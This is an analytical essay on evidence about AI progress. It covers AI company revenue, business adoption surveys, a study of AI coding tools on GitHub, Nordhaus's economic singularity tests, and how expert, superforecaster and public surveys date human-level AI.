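Reports disagree on OpenAI's run rate, its current pace of sales expressed as a yearly total. The Russian article puts it at about $50 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources that month who put it at almost $70 billion. The lower number fits the quarterly revenue much better. Sales of $10 billion in a quarter equal an average run rate of $40 billion, and growth of 50% a quarter would raise that to about $49 billion by the end of September. To reach $70 billion, the run rate would have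 had to rise 75% in about six weeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate did not grow over the next two months and that quarterly results were almost 20% below the company's projections.

The two companies' revenue totals are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of its models' sales through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud sales of its models. This difference doesn't affect either company's growth rate as long as that company keeps the same method.

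Revenue depends on the number of customers, how much they use and what they pay, so it can rise quickly without a better model. The number of customers who pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September 2026. Customers it already had at the start of that period were spending about nine times as much by the end. Low prices may also have increased sales. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

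A slowdown in revenue is equally weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would grow 4.6-fold a year and match the output of the US economy in about four years. Growth has to slow well before that, however capable the models become. The two companies' combined sales are now about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of US output. Sales this small can grow several-fold without visibly changing national statistics.

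### How many firms use AI, and how much they gain

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10%. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share was 17% to 18%. Most of that near-doubling within weeks comes from the new wording, so joining the two series overstates the growth in adoption.

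A yes in this survey can mean anything from one employee using a chatbot to a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Surveys about earnings therefore give a better idea of how much firms gain from AI. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%. Many individuals also use AI, but most don't pay for it. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users.

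### More code, but few more finished programs

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same week would have been less reliable, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

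The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all the tools at each stage of the work.

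| Stage | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and above 1, enough of one can make up for almost any shortage of the other. For a single stage with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

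output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the work that AI supplies, H is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' own model links several such stages.

If this is right, better coding models may barely affect the number of finished programs until AI also takes over reviewing and releasing them. Output could then rise abruptly even if AI had been improving steadily. On the study's rounded figures, autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside developers added 20%, which accounts for the whole 30%. Autonomous agents seem to have added little to releases so far.

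Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

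### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposes a set of tests for whether a much larger change is coming. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He argues that rapid progress in computing doesn't necessarily affect overall growth, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers can't supply.

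The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time across the whole economy. If computing gets 10% cheaper every year relative to everything else, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on other goods changes by about (σ − 1) × 10% a year. If σ is 1.25, the ratio grows by 2.5% a year, and the economy gradually shifts towards its fastest-improving part. If σ is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of spending, and its progress eventually stops mattering for growth.

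The same reasoning applies to production, but there is also a feedback effect because machines can help produce more machines. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth stays modest for decades and then "goes off the charts after about 70 years". The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. Steady technical progress can therefore make economic growth speed up, in addition to producing the apparent bend that comes from a chart's scale.

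Nordhaus derived seven signs that such a change was approaching and checked them against US data.

| Sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
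| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.4% in 1960–1990 to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

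Even the positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth takes off once capital receives about 80% of income, which the United States would reach around 2100 at the recent rate of increase. Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics understated growth, and estimated that counting the value of people's free time online would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

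The tests are good evidence that the economy had not yet begun to accelerate. They are much weaker as forecasts, because projecting a share to 2100 assumes its growth rate will stay the same, which is the point in dispute.

#### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's tests every month with 12 indicators. In July 2026, six were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The lab kept three of his indicators and dropped the ratio of capital to output, partly because it expects that ratio to fall eventually in an economy where machines build machines.

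The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which resemble the two tests that were positive in 2015. Both continue old trends. The lab compares recent values with a range centred on each indicator's trend level in 2010, so a series that has risen steadily since then can count as strong evidence without speeding up. The rise in capital's share also depends on how economists define that share. Haver Analytics excludes taxes on production and imports, including the recently increased customs duties, and finds no AI-driven fall in workers' share up to early 2026.

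Output and productivity growth, the most direct measures, were neutral. This fits poorly with the view of Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, who said in February that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, as reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). In this theory, companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which holds down measured productivity, and benefit only later. According to AllMind's summary of the article, Brynjolfsson estimated US productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%, against a ten-year average of 1.4%.

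His estimate relied on a provisional figure of 3.7% for economic growth in the last quarter. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, gives an estimate of about 1.9% for the same year, just below the long-run average. The two estimates differ by about as much as the effect economists are trying to detect.

### Slow adoption or late data

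Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect measured AI capability to rise steeply while productivity stays flat. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods, the products built on them and the use of those products advance at different speeds. Researchers can improve a model within months. Developers need longer to turn it into a product reliable enough for a hospital or a bank, and organisations take longest because they have to change jobs, rules and habits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace, even if its abilities grow quickly.

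The GitHub study supports their argument, since developers adopted the tools quickly but finished only slightly more software. Anthropic's revenue is harder to reconcile with a timescale of decades, although much of it comes from programming, where companies can try new tools without waiting for regulatory approval. Their argument applies least to AI research, because AI companies can use a new model before anyone else does. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not stop AI from speeding up its own development.

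Others reply that economic statistics arrive too late to reveal a recent change of pace. When Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its indicators in June, Brynjolfsson warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". Statistics can also be heavily revised, as when the US government cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The Stanford tracker also averages each indicator over a year. If AI had raised productivity growth by one percentage point on 1 January 2026, the average for the year to June would have risen by only half a point, less than the gap between the two estimates of productivity growth for 2025.

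Because of the delay, flat productivity in mid-2026 is weak evidence on whether AI progress sped up in late 2025. But it is not evidence that progress did speed up, and the delay becomes a less convincing explanation with each year that productivity fails to rise.

Interest rates and investment should react sooner because they depend on expectations. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated real interest rates as neutral in its June edition and as mild evidence in July, though heavy government borrowing can also raise them. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026.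 They calculate that such spending makes sense if the firms think a boom could multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. But executives and investors base these expectations partly on the same benchmark and revenue charts as everyone else, so their spending is not independent evidence that an upturn is near.

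## Surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI

People have surveyed AI researchers for more than fifty years about when machines will match humans. In 1973 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, published a poll of 67 computer scientists. Most thought a computer with adult human intelligence was at least 50 years away. By January 2015, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, had found twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI.

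The best known of the twelve dates from 2012 and 2013, and its results first appeared in 2014. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report that respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. But the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group also had the highest response rate. People who attend such a conference probably find that goal more realistic than researchers who work on specific applications, such as software that reads mammograms.

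### How AI Impacts turns opinions into a date

AI Impacts has tried to avoid that problem by inviting everyone who published at leading AI venues in a given year. Its first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), covered two machine-learning conferences. The latest covered five conferences and a journal.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury duty, and to consider what is feasible rather than what companies would adopt. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. A system that outperformed every scientist and lawyer would still fall short if no robot could fix a sink as well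 and as cheaply as a plumber.

Respondents answer in one of two formats. Some name the years by which the chance of human-level AI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate the chance by fixed dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Fixed dates tend to produce later forecasts, even though the two formats should give the same results, so AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses both and combines the answers.

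Each respondent supplies three points on a probability curve. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averages everyone's curves year by year. The published date is the year in which the averaged curve passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

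Averaging the respondents' probability curves can shift the published date by decades. Suppose 55 of 100 respondents think the chance of human-level AI will reach 50% after 30 years, and the other 45 think it will take 500 years. The median answer is 30 years. But if everyone assumes a constant chance per year, the averaged curve doesn't pass 50% until year 76, because the 45 longer forecasts lower the average. News reports often describe the published date as the year the typical researcher expects, but it can be much later than that.

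AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that all of these estimates assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A world war would clearly break that assumption, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether a long, deliberate pause in AI development would also break it.

### How the dates moved

The table gives the results of all four surveys. The second date column is for "full automation of labour", a milestone that AI Impacts asked different respondents about.

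| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | 50% date, full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The numbers for it come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and excluded people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 paper gives the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence as 2060, a year later than the original announcement.

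In 2022 AI Impacts described the expected wait for human-level AI as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six years had passed, so the expected date had moved only about two years earlier, although the period included GPT-3 and large advances in image recognition and protein folding.

The forecast date then moved 12 years earlier between two surveys taken little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, in November 2022, and many researchers seem to have changed their minds at about the same time as the public. By December 2024 the date had moved another five years earlier. Over the whole period, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, and nearly all of the change in the date came after ChatGPT's release.

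If researchers could foresee that they would bring their dates forward again, they should do so now, so this trend alone is a weak reason to expect a date of 2037 in the next survey. A run of revisions in one direction can mean that people respond too slowly to evidence, but it can also happen by luck. There have been only three revisions, and if each were independent and equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

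A single date also leaves out the chance that the milestone arrives much earlier. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. According to a comment in the forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, it gave a 25% chance by 2032. Someone who plans only for 2047 therefore ignores a one-in-four chance, on the researchers' forecast, that the milestone arrives at least 15 years earlier.

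### Every task, or every occupation

Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour therefore shouldn't come much later than the task milestone, and could come earlier. Yet researchers put it 56 years later in the latest survey and about 105 years later in the 2022 survey.

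The two questions went to different respondents, as a reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out, so the gap doesn't mean that the same researchers contradicted themselves, though people often describe it that way. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions to begin with, which makes the gap better evidence about the effect of wording.

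The questions leading up to the milestone differ too. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 774 people in the occupation group of the 2023 survey first estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be replaced, and only after that gave a date for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured the job they think is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of a very capable machine. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts considers the size of the gap unexplained, though the different definitions and questions may account for part of it.

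An earlier survey suggests that researchers' forecasts depend less on the exact terms of a definition than on the general idea it brings to mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers from late 2019, when researchers gave dates for a much easier milestone, in which machines do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The date for a 50% chance was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022 for machines doing every task. Dropping the hardest tenth of all tasks should have produced an earlier date if respondents had weighed the terms carefully.

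Changing the wording of the question shifts the forecast date by far more than eight years of AI progress did. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer, to 2042, but the date for full automation is still 56 years later, in 2098. The two dates even moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when full automation moved 26 years later and high-level machine intelligence moved slightly earlier. Both have come much closer since 2022. The finding that researchers have shortened their forecasts since ChatGPT is therefore fairly robust, but the surveys don't give a similarly robust reason to choose 2042 over 2098.

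In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers critics by showing that four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. It can't defend its dates for human-level AI in the same way.

### What researchers think about the pace

The surveys also included a direct question about acceleration. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that 67% of respondents thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 10% thought the reverse. In 2023, most respondents again chose the second half and about a quarter saw no difference, according to class slides by Cao, Stedham and Herzog.

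These answers are weaker evidence of a change of pace than they seem, because the question doesn't say whether to compare growth factors or yearly gains, and yearly gains rise even on a steady exponential. The median respondent in 2016 also had a career of only six years, and so was comparing one three-year period with another. But many respondents had lived through the rise of deep learning, which may well have been a real change of pace.

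Respondents are also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, about half of respondents gave it at least an even chance.

Researchers sounded more doubtful when the 2016 survey asked about specific outcomes two years after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at all tasks, and a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide. The shorter period explains some of the difference. But people may also rate an argument more highly after reading its steps than they would its conclusion alone.

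The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* sees another inconsistency. If there is an even chance that progress becomes ten times as fast once machines can do every task, any remaining jobs should not take another 50 years to automate. The commenter suspects that many respondents don't think about the question very carefully.

More recent forecasts concern the growth rate itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is less than the tripling in the forecast, but it came three years earlier.

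Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) held long interviews with 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, gradually turning from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen next. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems most useful for research to themselves. If they are right, most survey respondents will be judging the pace of progress from models well behind the best.

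### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has received new questions roughly every month since June 2025. The institute uses "expert" broadly, so the panel includes 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from the AI industry.

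A sample of the public answers the same questions, as do sixty superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts' effort gives some protection against careless answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in total.

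In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. This definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' milestone because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. But it requires more skill than most people's idea of human-level AI, since matching an average accountant or translator would not be enough.

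The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for a human-level AI system of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% in both groups. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen.

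Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% roughly gives their overall probabilities, so 2050 is not the year by which they see an even chance of artificial general intelligence.

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional date is about 2057. This is approximate, because the panelist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date, but the condition clearly makes the published date several years earlier than an unconditional one. The later date is the better one to compare with AI Impacts' dates.

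The institute also asks what the panel will agree on, not whether the system will exist. This avoids arguments about who decides, but the panel may not agree until years after the event. Forecasts of agreement can also confuse readers. In an earlier survey, experts expected that 23% of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two claims differ, because someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

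AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so some of the movement in its dates could come from a change in who answers. Asking the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. One reason to take it seriously is that the 2019 survey's organisers also went back to a small group who had answered in 2016, and that group's date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the difference could easily be chance.

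The institute asked its panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate how large an effect AI will have by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small, given that the best measured time horizon more than tripled over the same nine months.

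The panel also expects a long gap between the software milestones METR charts and artificial general intelligence. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, though a new model nearly reached their forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The experts' conditional date for artificial general intelligence is about 20 years after their date for the eight-hour tasks. A forecaster who believes that automated programming will soon speed up all other AI research would expect a much shorter gap.

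### Who answers, and when

Nine in ten of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not answer. This would skew the results if their views differ from those of the people who did, and a researcher who thinks human-level AI is near may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

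In the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano suggested a way to judge how much response bias matters. His example was the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 20%. With the same bias, a view held by half of respondents would be held by only a quarter of those invited. That is a large error, but correcting it would not reduce a common opinion to a fringe one.

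For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared response rates between groups and found that most were similar. This suggests that respondents largely resembled non-respondents in traits that can be looked up, but it doesn't show whether their opinions differed from those of otherwise similar people who didn't respond.

A second gap in the sample probably biases the forecasts in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that, according to AI Impacts, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues the survey samples. These researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they work with unreleased models and so know more, or because they joined their companies already expecting it soon and stand to gain if those companies succeed.

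Groups with a strong interest in the subject can give much earlier dates. The organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders surveyed attendees in February 2026, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median date of 2033 for artificial general intelligence.

Old answers are a more serious problem in a field that changes this fast. AI Impacts published its latest results 21 months after collecting the responses, and in that time the longest time horizon on METR's chart grew at least 16-fold. If researchers changed their forecasts as much in those 21 months as they did between 2023 and 2024, the dates in the survey differed by several years from the ones they would have given when it was published.

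The Forecasting Research Institute's answers are newer but still predate METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to that report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. People who announce such changes are self-selected, so their views are weak evidence of what most researchers now think.

A small poll from October 2026 is more recent but much rougher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Of these, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The middle answer therefore falls around 2030, decades before the institute's date.

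Much of that difference probably comes from the definition. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Someone could believe today's models meet this description while doubting that they will outperform top professionals in every office job before 2050. Over half of respondents thought artificial general intelligence requires a fundamental breakthrough. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way on the first figure. Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews recruited them.

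### Whether AI researchers are experts on timing

Researchers know which methods work, which problems remain and what their colleagues are trying. That knowledge helps most in forecasting the next year or two. When human-level AI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and whether AI speeds up its own development, and most machine-learning researchers have no special training in any of these.

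AI Impacts and its co-authors wrote of the 2023 survey that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports. In BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres cites a 2012 study in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. That study is limited evidence about today's researchers, since only predictions whose dates had already passed could be judged wrong.

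Disagreement among experts is another reason for caution. In the institute's 2025 surveys, cited in the forecasting review, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. They had access to the same public evidence, so at least one of these groups weighed it badly.

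Superforecasters, by contrast, have a proven record of prediction but know less about the field. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* considers their forecasts weak evidence too, because they made very inaccurate predictions about computing power and earned their reputation on near-term political events. Skill at predicting such events may not carry over to a technology decades away. The dates the two groups gave in 2026 differ by only three years, but their agreement adds little confidence if both rely on the same published trends and on each other's forecasts.

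## Surveys of the public on human-level AI

Pollsters often ask people how they feel about AI but seldom when they expect it to match humans. The few results on timing seem to conflict. When pollsters describe human-level AI loosely, the public tends to give much earlier dates than AI researchers do. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a specific software milestone in 2026, the public gave a later date than the experts did.

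### Early dates for a broad milestone

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report, gives median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also used AI Impacts' method of averaging all respondents' probability curves, and the average curve reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 when applied to AI researchers' answers from 2016.

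The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were somewhat more doubtful than other Americans, giving a median probability of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068, but they still expected the milestone much sooner than AI researchers did. GovAI also cites Toby Walsh's survey, in which the median date was 2039 among readers of a news article about AI and 2061 among experts.

The public still gave early dates for human-level AI after ChatGPT came out. In a 2023 US poll by the research company Public First, the average date was between 2023 and 2029, and 28% of respondents said it had already happened. When Public First repeated the question a year later, 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% in 2023.

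The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have its own experiences. It surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 1,232 people in 2021 and ran two more waves in 2023. In 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI was five years. Sentience is different from the ability to do people's work, so this forecast does not show when respondents expected machines to replace them.

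### A later date for a specific milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes about 1,400 members of the public. Many were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. In April and May 2026, it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

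Yet the public nearly agreed with the experts about the end of 2026. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Claude Mythos Preview passed the public's forecast before the survey closed, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. They imply that the horizon would double in about eight months and then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings. Exponential growth bias alone doesn't explain this, because someone who expected linear growth would expect the horizon to increase by another 1.5 hours every eight months and reach eight hours in the spring of 2029. The superforecasters' date of 2028 roughly matches linear growth from their own short-term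 forecast. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, it would grow from three hours to eight in about six months.

The two median answers may have come from different people, so perhaps few respondents held both views. But many must have either expected progress to slow sharply or answered the long-term question without thinking about the short-term one.

Public and expert forecasts are sometimes close. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public how likely AI was to have subjective experience by various years. Both groups put the chance at about 71% by 2100.

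| Milestone | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% date (Zhang and Dafoe) | 2026 | 2061 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% date (Walsh) | 2039 | 2061 |
| Subjective experience in AI, chance by 2100 | 71% | 71% |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success, 50% date | 2037 | 2030 |

The comparison in the top row is not exact, because AI Impacts gave the researchers it surveyed a stricter definition. The table also combines different groups of people, surveyed up to ten years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives dates for artificial general intelligence from experts and superforecasters but not from the public, so the people who chose 2037 for eight-hour tasks might also give a late date for human-level AI. In that case, there would be no contradiction.

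### Possible reasons for the difference

#### Vague definitions

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that different definitions of human-level AI explained why the public expected it so much sooner than researchers did. They thought the gap was too large for that, and they had found similar results in a pilot survey in July 2017. The pilot's respondents, recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

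The pilot is weaker support than they suggest. GovAI says the pilot used AI Impacts' definition, but the wording GovAI reproduces requires only "the intelligence of an average human being". AI Impacts' milestone is much harder to reach, so the pilot does not show that the public would give early dates for it. The pilot does suggest that people pay little attention to the details of a definition, because respondents did not give higher probabilities than in the 2018 survey, even though the milestone was fairly easy.

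A loose definition also leaves people to decide which humans the machine has to match. In summer 2026, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of various people. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that those who thought AI was better than humans outnumbered those who thought it was worse by 4 percentage points. The margin was 27 points when the comparison was with the average high school student and 45 with the average toddler. It was 13 points when AI was compared with Democrats and 15 with Republicans, even though those two groups include a large share of the humans in the general comparison.

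A question about eight-hour software tasks is much less open to interpretation, and it makes people think of something difficult. AI researchers similarly give much later dates when the questions have them consider particular occupations.

#### A belief that human-level AI already exists

People who think human-level AI is already here make the average predicted date earlier. In Public First's 2023 poll, 28% of people thought so. If the poll's average is a median that counts everyone, then in a group of 100 it falls at about the 22nd-earliest date among the other 72 people. The average therefore matches the prediction of someone in the earliest third of those who think human-level AI is still to come.

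This belief may largely explain the early dates people have given since ChatGPT's release, but it explains less of the 2018 result. In that survey, three quarters of respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 70% or less, so at most a quarter could have been sure that it already existed.

The belief can't bring forward respondents' predicted dates for eight-hour tasks in the same way. METR's chart showed a record of 1.5 hours, so anyone who knew that number could see AI had not reached the milestone. No equivalent measurement exists for "human-level", and respondents can reasonably disagree about whether a fluent chatbot qualifies.

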